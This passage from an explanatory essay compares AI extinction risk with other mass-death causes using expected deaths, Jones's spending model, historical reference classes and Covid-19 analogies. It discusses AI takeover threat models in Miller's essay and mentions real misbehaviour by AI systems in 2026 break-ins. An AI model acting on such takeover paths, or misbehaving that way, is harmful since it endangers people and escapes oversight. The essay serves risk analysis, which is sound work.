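Here *u* is the smallest epidemic counted and *α* sets how quickly larger ones become rarer. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that *α* is below 1. If it is 0.5, for example, epidemics ten times as large are only about three times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the average than the one before, and the average has no limit. In reality the world's population limits the average, and Cirillo and Taleb say that the risk isn't literally infinite.

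Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, proposed replacing the power law with a log-normal curve, which also has a heavy tail but a finite average. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) used both curves to calculate the expected final toll of Covid-19 when it had killed about a million people. The power law gave infinity and the log-normal curve gave 109 million. The paper describes this as only a mathematical exercise and even the lower answer as an exaggeration.

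Covid-19 went on to kill more than 7 million people by the official count, and about 20 million by the estimate of excess deaths that Righetti uses. This toll doesn't refute either curve, because on both a typical epidemic kills far fewer people than the mean. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) argues that the mean of such a variable is so far out in the tail that one almost never observes it, and that forecasters should predict other things. They could, for example, give separate probabilities for epidemics that kill more than 1 million, 10 million and 100 million people.

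Righetti's own forecast shows how much expected deaths can depend on unlikely but very deadly outcomes. He modelled attacks by individuals or very small groups, multiplying estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, how often an epidemic would follow and how many people it would kill. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent range for the second figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a lower central estimate of 8,000.

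The 14,000 is the median of his simulated results, but the average must be higher because the range stretches so far upwards. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. A reader adding a row to the table needs the average, although it is less certain than the median.

An expected yearly toll also does not show how unevenly the deaths would be spread over time. At an added risk of 1.2 percentage points a year, there is an 89 per cent chance that no extra epidemic happens in a decade. A government that spent heavily on preventing one would therefore most likely see no visible benefit in that time, but it would soon see patients recover if it reopened a clinic.

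### Years of life, future people and deaths still avoidable

People lose different amounts of life depending on the age at which they die. The AIDS patients in the South African study lost an average of 6.7 years each and the infected babies 45. Adjusting for this makes little difference to the aid closure. Of the 14.1 million deaths that researchers projected by 2030, 4.5 million were of children under five, according to CIDRAP's *USAID defunding could lead to 14 million deaths worldwide from infectious diseases*. If each of these children loses 60 years and everyone else 25, the average is 36 years, about what the average person alive today would lose in an extinction. Measuring in years of life would lower the rank of lead more, since it kills mainly older people through heart disease. Even so, changing the unit might change a row's figure by a factor of about five, while the two extinction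 rows differ by a factor of a hundred.

The table counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which no other harm in the table would do. How much that matters is a moral question, and the answer can outweigh every other number in the comparison (see the objection about tiny probabilities below).

The people who died in 2025 because of the aid closure also cannot be saved, so what a government could achieve now depends on the deaths still to come. The Center for Global Development looked at new commitments as well as money spent, and calculated that the fall in commitments could cause between 670,000 and 1.6 million deaths a year if commitments did not recover. It expected far fewer deaths if Congress preserved most of the health and humanitarian budget, as then seemed likely.

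The same applies to AI. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios, safeguards cut the yearly risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, which would prevent 127,500 expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 15 million people. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the avoidable share for extinction, so it may be possible to prevent most of the 8.2 million expected deaths in the table, or almost none.

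Finally, a single probability does not show how unsure people are of it. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that the chance of extinction within ten years is 0.01 per cent, but allows a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 per cent. The average, weighted by confidence, is 0.109 per cent, which gives almost 900,000 expected deaths a year. Even though this person sounds like a sceptic, they have to rank extinction level with the aid closure. Someone would have to be nearly certain that the higher estimate is wrong to rank extinction near the bottom of the table.

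### What Charles Jones thinks it is worth paying

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, converts the risk into money in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starting from Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity to avoid infection. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Jones suggests that if the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19, a similar effort might be worthwhile.

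His main argument uses the *value of a statistical life*, which American agencies set at about $10 million when they write safety rules. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

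Jones then asks how much a society should spend when spending lowers the risk but leaves less to consume. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent does as much good as the last dollar consumed, which leads to this condition:

*s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

In this equation *s* is the share of GDP spent, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones expresses the value of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, about 180 for an average American. With inputs he considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 per cent.

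The full model adds diminishing returns. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before:

*remaining risk = fixed part + removable part × e^(−k × spending)*

The constant *k* measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent and comes once, after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, which takes the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. Later generations count for nothing. Under these assumptions the model's optimum is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also changed the inputs one at a time:

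| Change to the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
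| One future generation counts, as large as today's | 29.5% |

More effective spending lowers the optimum from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The average optimum was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

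### Do the sums add up?

The baseline optimum is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person at present incomes. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost. The equations seem to include ten years of the spending's effect but subtract only one year of lost consumption.

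If the cost covers all ten years, the optimum for a 1 per cent risk falls to zero, and 15.8 per cent becomes the optimum for a 10 per cent risk. Most of the random runs would probably also give an optimum of zero. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones still recommended spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

This problem doesn't affect the simpler argument. If one accepts the agencies' value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year. Over ten years that is about $2,900 for each American, and it would pay for itself if it cut the risk from 1 to 0.97 per cent. With the effectiveness Jones assumes, it would achieve less than half of that reduction. But his assumption is a guess, and a few cheap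 precautions might do far better.

The money might also do harm, which Jones's formula rules out by assuming that risk can only fall as spending rises. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and feared that $100 billion a year might increase the risk on balance. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with superintelligence is to slow AI down drastically, and that people won't do that because AI is too valuable to them. Jones's cost figures don't include what people would lose by waiting longer for AI.

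### Does spending on Covid-19 show what is worth paying?

Jones concedes that the 4 per cent Americans gave up doesn't prove that 4 per cent was worth giving up, because a society can overspend in a panic or underspend through neglect. In an earlier study, he and two colleagues used the value of a statistical life and an assumed mortality rate of 0.44 per cent to estimate that avoiding the pandemic entirely would be worth 28 per cent of GDP, which is seven times what Americans actually gave up.

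There is a further problem with the benchmark. The 0.3 per cent describes people who died despite the precautions, whereas the benefit of the precautions lies in the deaths that they prevented. At present incomes, 4 per cent of GDP is about $3,400 a person. At $10 million a life, the sacrifice was worthwhile if it prevented roughly 116,000 American deaths, about a tenth as many as occurred. It may well have done so, but one can't tell from the two percentages that Jones compares. (Lost schooling and other harms outside GDP would raise the number required.)

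Jones replies that Covid-19 only illustrates the size of the sums, and that his results come from the value of a statistical life. This is fair, since removing the pandemic from the paper would not change any number in the model. The objection then applies to the $10 million value, which agencies use for risks such as car and aeroplane accidents.

In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025), another economist, agrees that society should invest significantly but doubts that this value carries over to extinction. She points out that people who stay at home in a pandemic mostly protect themselves, and that a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. If AI could kill everyone, a country that paid to prevent this would protect all the others too, so each country has a reason to let another pay. People may also not regard extinction as the sum of eight billion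 separate deaths.

She therefore looked at what the United States spends on defence against asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending halved the risk of an impact that would kill all or much of the country's population. Over ten years this lowered the probability by 0.0012 percentage points, equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives in a population of 340 million. The government paid about $750,000 per expected life saved. At that price, removing a 1 per cent risk of death from AI would be worth $7,500 a person instead of $100,000.

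But low spending on asteroid defence is no better evidence of what people value than high spending on Covid-19. In a 2023 poll, 60 per cent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9 per cent thought NASA should not do it at all. Chevalier suggests that the public may care a lot about extinction but struggle to judge very small probabilities, and so put little pressure on politicians. Still, the two cases show that the price people put on a life in practice can differ by a factor of ten or more between dangers. If an analyst takes the price from a single past crisis, the answer will depend largely on which crisis they chose.

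### Would tiny probabilities dominate every decision?

Critics of comparing risks by expected deaths worry that a large enough catastrophe would outweigh everything else, however unlikely it was. Anyone could then claim unlimited money by describing a terrible enough disaster.

If one counts only people alive today, a disaster can kill at most 8.2 billion people, so its expected death toll is small if its probability is low enough. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction within ten years amounts to 820 expected deaths a year, far fewer than the aid closure caused, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to less than one a year.

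The result changes when future people count fully. If extinction would prevent ten trillion future lives, a number chosen for illustration, the one-in-a-million chance equals a million deaths a year, which matches the table's upper figure for the aid closure. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept that this reasoning goes too far for a democratic government, because it would justify reducing the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that it already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

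Jones's model behaves as they would hope, since the optimum falls to zero when the risk is 0.1 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates how much consumption society should give up every year, for ever, to make sure that advanced AI brings abundance and not extinction. Even with inputs of 1 per cent, chosen to match the very low estimate of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the answer was at least 10 per cent, and with somewhat stronger aversion to risk it was nearly all consumption. But 1 per cent is not a tiny probability, and most people would pay a good deal to avoid a 1 per cent chance of being killed.

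Governments already deal with asteroid impacts, which have a tiny and fairly well-measured probability of causing vast harm. Chevalier puts the chance of an impact that might cause civilisation to collapse at about one in 700,000 a year. Even if such an impact killed everyone, the expected toll would be fewer than 12,000 deaths a year. The United States spends roughly $300 million a year on the problem, a very small share of the federal budget.

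The objection still has some force for AI because nobody can measure the probability as astronomers can for asteroids. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.01 per cent has no data to refute someone who says 0.0001 per cent, and the expected deaths differ by a factor of a hundred. Very small chances of benefit and harm can also cancel out. If a safety programme has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and an equal chance of causing it, perhaps by helping a careless company to catch up, its expected benefit is zero however many lives are at stake.

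## Choosing which past events count as comparable

Because nobody can measure the risk from AI directly, people look at similar past events and ask how many ended badly. The events they treat as similar form a *reference class*, and the share that ended badly is the *base rate*.

Looking at how similar past cases turned out often works well. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school course on decision making and expected to have a proposal ready in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and their own project ended up taking eight.

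Kahneman's team had an obvious class to use, but AI belongs to many. It is a new technology, a consumer product, a possible weapon and something that governments choose to permit or restrict, and each class has its own base rate. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It affects ordinary forecasts too, since a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one life expectancy as a smoker and another as a runner. The usual advice is to pick the narrowest class with enough cases for reliable statistics. But there are no past cases of superhuman AI, and the wider classes give different estimates.

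Different classes of past events give very different estimates of AI risk. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects base rates from classes as different as invasive species, recalled cars and asteroid impacts. Depending on how one combines them, the starting estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six.

### Counting catastrophes

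Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, used a much broader class in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and kept every event that killed at least 0.1 per cent of the world's population at the time. That left 85 events, including 33 wars and 28 famines. He then narrowed the list to events that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than ten years. Seventeen events met this standard, 11 of them since 1500, which is a rate of about 2 per cent a year. An event of that size today would kill at least 82 million people.

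Among events that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity, Steinhardt found that those ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare. An event that kills a tenth of humanity should therefore have about a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year, or 5 per cent over 25 years. For smaller events, the rule predicts too many. At the 0.1 per cent threshold it predicts 0.2 events a year, but the lists contain only 0.08 a year, perhaps because historians recorded fewer of the smaller disasters.

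The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. No event since 1962 has killed 1 per cent of humanity within ten years, so counting from then gives a rate of zero. But even if the chance of such an event were 2 per cent a year, there would be a 27 per cent chance of going 64 years without one, so its absence doesn't prove that the world has become safer. Steinhardt suspects that famines have declined permanently because farming and food storage have improved, but that wars may return.

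He also asks whether years are the right unit for measuring how often catastrophes happen. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years. If catastrophes depended on economic growth rather than time, there should be far more per decade now than in the past, but he doesn't see this in the data.

The choice of unit matters even more in his second reference class, the extinction of other species. A typical species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in a given year. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread across the world, about 34 per cent of mammal species disappeared. Per century, that is still only about 0.1 per cent. But if the relevant event is the arrival of a more capable species, which happens once, the figure is 34 per cent. (Climate change contributed to these extinctions too.)

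Steinhardt notes that none of the catastrophes on his list was caused by a new technology, and treats this as a reason to expect less harm from AI. This finding depends on his sources. Wikipedia's lists of wars and famines leave out leaded petrol because it was neither a war nor a famine and had no clear start date. Yet even the lower estimates of deaths from lead add up to about 20 million from 1990 to 2019, or roughly 0.4 per cent of the 1990 population. If petrol caused a quarter of those deaths, it would meet the 0.1 per cent threshold.

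His forecast for AI rests mostly on his own judgement rather than on a base rate. He observes that past catastrophes came from things that copy themselves, such as germs, or from groups of people acting together, and that AI systems could do both. He therefore adds 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent chance that something kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. That addition makes up two-thirds of his total, and counting past events helps to separate it from the rest.

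### Deaths caused by governments

Someone who thinks the danger comes from bad decisions about AI might instead count mass deaths caused by governments as comparable. The largest peacetime case is the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign Mao Zedong began in 1958 to industrialise the country and move peasants into communes.

Local officials who wanted to please their superiors reported enormous harvests. The state set its grain quotas by these reports, so it took food that the villages needed. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao, who dismissed him and started a purge of people with similar views. After that, an official who reported hunger risked his career and possibly his life. People went on dying until 1962. In Anhui, the worst-hit province, about 18 per cent of the population died.

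Estimates of deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine range from about 3.5 million to 55 million. Yang Jisheng, a journalist who used his position at the state news agency to gain access to provincial archives, estimated 36 million. The historian Frank Dikötter, who also worked in Chinese archives, estimated at least 45 million. Officials left many deaths unregistered, and researchers disagree about how many people would have died in those years anyway.

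About 3 billion people were alive in 1959, so Steinhardt's stricter threshold was 30 million deaths. The famine's death toll is above that threshold by Yang's estimate but below it by an estimate of 15 million, so historians' disagreement about one country can change how many events count as global catastrophes. Including the famine barely changes a rate based on 11 events in five centuries, but it determines whether the count since 1950 is one or zero.

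The famine shows how suppressing bad news can prolong a disaster, which is worth checking for in AI companies and the governments that supervise them. But it can't supply a base rate on its own, and it is on the list because it was the worst. Calculating a rate requires counting the opportunities for such an event. One famine of this size in the 76 years since 1950 is about 1.3 per cent a year. If each country counts separately, with 150 countries on average, the rate is one case in 11,400 country-years, or about 0.009 per cent per country each year. The first figure suits a danger that arises once for the whole world, and the second suits one that each government creates or avoids for itself. People who argue about AI disagree about which kind of danger it poses.

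The class also has no clear boundary. Governments start most wars and organise most forced labour, so 39 of Steinhardt's 85 events could belong to it even before one decides which of the 28 famines to blame on governments.

### Technologies that people feared

People who want to reassure others about AI compare it with earlier technologies that caused alarm but turned out to be tolerable. The political scientist Ian Bremmer did this in September 2026 when he responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He wrote for GZERO Media that scribes smashed early printing presses because they feared for their jobs, that newspapers worried radio would keep children "up at the jazz rate forever", and that television was supposed to rot people's brains.

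None of these fears was about mass death. They show that people overestimate what new media will do to jobs and children, which is a different mistake from overestimating how many people something will kill. The list also leaves out technologies that people feared with good reason, such as leaded petrol. Some technologies, such as cars in Britain, became more tolerable because people were afraid enough to regulate them.

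Bremmer expects rogue AI systems and malicious users to cause crises, possibly with loss of life, and wants an independent world body to oversee AI as central banks oversee finance. He has two better arguments against panic than the list: nobody has explained clearly how AI would end the world, and AI companies profit from hype.

Freitas-Groff tried to do the same exercise with numbers. He listed inventions that might have looked threatening in their time and asked how likely the next one is to end humanity. None has done so yet, but it would be rash to conclude that the chance is zero. He therefore used a standard correction:

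*chance = (catastrophes so far + ½) / (inventions so far + 1)*

His lowest answer, 0.61 per cent, corresponds to a list of about 81 inventions, and his highest, 6.33 per cent, to a list of about seven. The lists differ only in how many harmless inventions someone chose to include. Applied to Bremmer's three panics, the formula gives a 12.5 per cent chance that the next one is justified, so those examples offer little reassurance.

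| What one counts | Cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Events that killed 1% of humanity within ten years, since 1500 | 11 | 2% a year |
| Events that killed 10% of humanity | Estimated from the trend | 0.2% a year |
| Policies as deadly as the Great Leap Forward, since 1950 | 1 in 76 years | 1.3% a year |
| The same, counted for each country | 1 in 11,400 | 0.009% a year |
| Threatening inventions that ended humanity, longest list | 0 in about 81 | 0.6% per invention |
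| Bremmer's panics that proved justified | 0 in 3 | 12.5% per panic |

Any list of past inventions is also biased as evidence about extinction risk. If one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be here to write the list, so no list can include an invention that caused human extinction. Our survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though this doesn't mean the true risk was high.

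### Lists of disasters

The economist James Miller takes the opposite approach to Bremmer in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay. He describes thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong and gives historical precedents for each. To show that a small group with better planning can take over a much larger society, he cites Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, the Normans in England, the Bolsheviks in Petrograd and the East India Company. He also includes Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him.

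Miller's essay succeeds in showing that worries about superintelligence follow existing patterns. Pizarro's conquest, for example, disproves the claim that a few hundred people could never seize an empire. But the essay's list of takeovers can't show how often such attempts succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed. Suppose it contains 15 successful takeovers. The success rate would be 50 per cent if another 15 groups with similar advantages tried and failed, but only 1 per cent if 1,485 did.

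The missing cases are easy to find. Miller argues that bureaucracies tend to gather power whatever their original purpose, and gives the US Department of Homeland Security as an example, but the government dismantled USAID, which was also a bureaucracy. When a reader asked about failed takeovers, Miller agreed in the comments that including successful defences would have strengthened *Precedents for the Unprecedented*.

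Miller wrote the essay with a lot of help from an AI system and says he couldn't have done it without that help. The same system could presumably have written an equally long list of false alarms. If lists of precedents are now this easy to produce, their length is even weaker evidence about the world than it used to be.

Miller's list and Bremmer's both lack a denominator, the number of cases in which the outcome could have gone either way. Merging the lists wouldn't provide one, because the result would depend on how hard each man had looked, and nobody would know what share of all past warnings they had found.

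### One case, many lessons

People who agree on which past case to compare with AI can still disagree about its lessons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. These works often draw opposite lessons.

Before the first atomic bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research on fission secret. One of the works reviewed finds that he had limited success but made physicists more aware of what their research could lead to. A second examines the Soviet spies who got into the Manhattan Project and concludes that AI companies can't count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety research. A third argues that secrecy does harm because it prevents good internal debate and destroys the trust countries need to cooperate.

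Researchers also disagree about the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Some take its rejection as a warning against any AI treaty that would preserve one country's lead. Others think it matters more that great powers discussed such a radical idea at all, and they want to revive it for AI. Some see the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model, while others see it as a warning about weak enforcement. Several researchers think inspectors could never check software the way they check uranium, but one thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors check computer chips instead.

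Much of this variety comes from people meaning different things by "nuclear". Hatz points out that the analogy "is not monolithic". It can refer to the scientists' early warnings, the arms race, a particular treaty or the safety rules for power stations, each with a different outcome.

Hatz defends the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons by arguing that much of its usefulness doesn't depend on the two being very similar. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, examples of what not to do, and bold proposals that might otherwise sound absurd. Researchers can also learn from finding that a nuclear policy doesn't suit AI. Wanting to learn more is a good reason to study history, but almost any past case would meet that standard, so it doesn't help anyone choose between cases. The analogy also can't yield a probability. Some of the works themselves warn that nuclear weapons are a single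 case, and nobody can rerun the Cold War to see how often it ends without a nuclear war.

### Do analogies make forecasts better?

Psychologists have found that people are easily swayed by irrelevant resemblances. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. He then asked 42 political science students how to resolve an imaginary international crisis, and their advice depended partly on irrelevant similarities to particular historical events. The groups were small and the students were not diplomats, but the coaches were judging something they knew well. In the same way, calling a government AI programme a "Manhattan Project" could change what people think it needs.

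People also tend to stop at the first analogy that suits them. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Officials compared it only with the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most comparable site. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to prove it was safe. Ten years later a tanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

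Green and Armstrong tested whether a more disciplined way of using similar conflicts would improve forecasts. They wrote descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and disguised those that had already happened. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and said which of the possible outcomes it implied. The researchers then used the outcome implied by the most similar conflict as the forecast.

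| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who thought of only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The published version, Green and Armstrong (2007), reports the same main results. Discussing the conflicts with colleagues didn't help, and neither did long experience of managing conflicts. In the 22 cases where experts overruled their own analogies, they were right 25 per cent of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

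The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is modest. The comparison used only eight conflicts, and unaided experts did better on one of them, the nurses' dispute. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted experts who couldn't think of any analogy as unaided, although this group did slightly better than the other unaided experts. People who can recall several similar conflicts may be better forecasters whatever method they use.

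The results apply only partly to AI. Pay disputes and takeovers are common, and many of the experts had been through one. Nobody has direct experience of a superintelligence, so forecasts about one can't be expected to reach the 60 per cent in the last row. The difference between using one analogy and using several does apply to AI. Someone who cites only leaded petrol, or only the printing press, is in the same position as the officials at Eastport.

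### A fairer way to choose

An analyst can reduce selection bias by fixing the list of cases before looking at how they turned out. This is difficult with famous cases such as Hiroshima, because the outcome is already known. It is easier with a list that someone else made for another purpose, such as every product that a national legislature considered banning between 1900 and 1980. The analyst can then count both the products that proved deadly and those that proved harmless. People with opposing views on AI should agree on the list and on what counts as a bad outcome, since either side could otherwise drop cases that weaken its argument.

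The next step is to score each case for likeness and difference. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, does this for a single case. In his Nobel lecture of 1945, Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that people who took too little of it would breed resistant bacteria. Stewart compares his warning with warnings about AI on five features:

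| Feature | Antibiotic resistance | AI risk, as Stewart saw it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warning came about 20 years before the problem was urgent | Similar so far |
| Novelty | New to medicine | Newer still |
| Scientific concern | Experts advising the British government in 1947 were unanimous | In a survey, 18% of machine learning experts called the problem unreal or unimportant |
| Complexity of the prediction | Several steps, each fairly easy for Fleming | Less evidence and weaker theory |
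| Feedback | Slow, but in time to correct some mistakes | Depends on how fast AI develops |

Britain considered restricting sales of penicillin in 1947, but in 1953 it allowed farmers to put antibiotics in animal feed. An official report did not call for a partial ban until 1969. Resistant infections now contribute to more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States. Fleming's warning about resistance proved correct, and some people tried to prevent the harm, so the case would fit badly in Bremmer's list or Miller's. A good method for choosing comparable events has to include such cases.

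These scores are judgements, and they go out of date. Stewart wrote that researchers couldn't study a superhuman intelligence in a laboratory as they could study bacteria. That is still true, but researchers can now examine real misbehaviour by less capable systems in the break-ins of 2026. If two people score the cases separately and publish their scores, others can at least see where they differ.

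Finally, the analyst should report the whole range of results. Freitas-Groff's range for extinction, spread evenly over 47 years, is 17,000 to 29 million expected deaths a year. The closure of USAID, at 500,000 to 1 million deaths in 2025, falls well inside this range. Even his averages, which range from 0.03 to 4 per cent depending on the method, are equivalent to between 52,000 and 7 million deaths a year. An analyst who reported only one reference class could put AI far above or far below the aid closure, even if all the historical facts were correct.

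## What Covid-19 and the 1976 swine flu show about warnings

Many people who argue about AI use Covid-19 to predict how governments will respond to warnings about AI. They argue that the officials, experts and journalists who misjudged the pandemic will also have to judge AI, and will probably repeat their mistakes whether or not AI resembles a virus. But they disagree about whether governments' mistake was doing too little or too much.

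### Two months in 2020

The argument that governments did too little relies mainly on the two months between the lockdown of Wuhan, where the outbreak began, and Britain's first lockdown.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January | China closes off Wuhan |
| 24–26 January | In a poll, 37% of Americans are "very concerned" about the virus spreading in their country |
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that many leading experts now expect a pandemic |
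| 21–27 February | Italy begins its first local lockdowns |
| 25 February | The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency, warns that disruption to everyday life may be severe |
| 8–10 March | Italy locks down a quarter of its population, then the whole country |
| 11 March | The World Health Organization calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency |
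| 23 March | Britain announces a national lockdown |

The American declaration came 40 days after the newspaper report, and the British lockdown 50 days after it.

### Krakovna's argument

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna applied lessons from those weeks to a scenario in which AI transforms the world gradually. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a *slow takeoff*, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

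Krakovna argued that Covid-19 gave institutions the chance to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem, and that most of them wasted it. A slow AI takeoff might seem safer than a sudden one because it would offer the same chance, with weaker AI systems to learn from.

Governments had experience with SARS, a related disease that spread less widely, but they failed to apply its lessons to Covid-19, which behaved somewhat differently and could spread from people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or prepare to test people. Because governments neglected cheap precautions against a danger that experts had described for years, Krakovna expected them to do worse with AI, where the danger is less tangible.

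People were also still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March. Anyone acting in time had to act before most people agreed, so they looked panicky while those who dismissed the danger looked prudent. Krakovna expected the same with AI, partly because people can always say that the newest system isn't real AI. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first.

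Krakovna noted that Britain later delayed its restrictions against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", and that Canada and Britain banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. But she also thought that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Practice seems to help, at least when the new warning resembles an earlier one. This is somewhat reassuring about AI systems that fail repeatedly in similar ways, but not about a danger that appears for the first time.

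### Where the comparison breaks down

Some people who replied to her in 2020 thought the timescales of Covid-19 and AI were too different. Most institutions had gone from inaction to action in about two months. That was too slow for a virus, but a two-month delay would matter little if AI became dangerous over several years. But governments had to decide quickly because hospitals were filling up, and AI may never produce an event that forces them to do the same.

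Others thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, since a previously unknown virus changed the world within weeks. Krakovna partly agreed, but said the response during 2020 is the best guide to a takeoff lasting months, and the lack of preparation in the years before the pandemic the best guide to a slow one.

A more important difference is that people build AI. Nobody can stop every new virus from appearing, so governments mostly have to limit the damage. With AI, the hope is to learn from the failures of weaker systems and never deploy the dangerous one. The right comparison would then be with what governments did before 2020 to prevent pandemics, and it is less clear that they did badly at that, given what they knew. AI is easier to prevent than a virus in that a government can forbid a company to build it, but harder in that customers, investors and lobbyists want it to spread.

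### Late, but stronger than expected

Governments and the public soon surprised many people who had expected them to fail. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a forum post of 13 June 2020, collects predictions that had turned out too gloomy. (An X-risk threatens humanity's existence or its whole future.) Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but more people obeyed than they expected. The economist Robin Hanson had warned governments not to expect much if they copied only a few surface features of China's policy, but New Zealand and Germany copied only some of its features and still suppressed their first waves. At the start of March, one contributor to the same forum had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths worldwide.

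The post describes the spread of Covid-19 using *R*, the average number of people each patient infects. If R is 1.5, a hundred cases lead to about 5,800 in the tenth round of infection, but if it is 0.7, they lead to only three. Without countermeasures, R would have been 3 or 4. European lockdowns brought it down to between 0.6 and 0.8, while in the United States, which had no coordinated national response, it stayed close to 1. The post suggests that Americans kept R near 1 by staying at home when cases rose and going out again when they fell.

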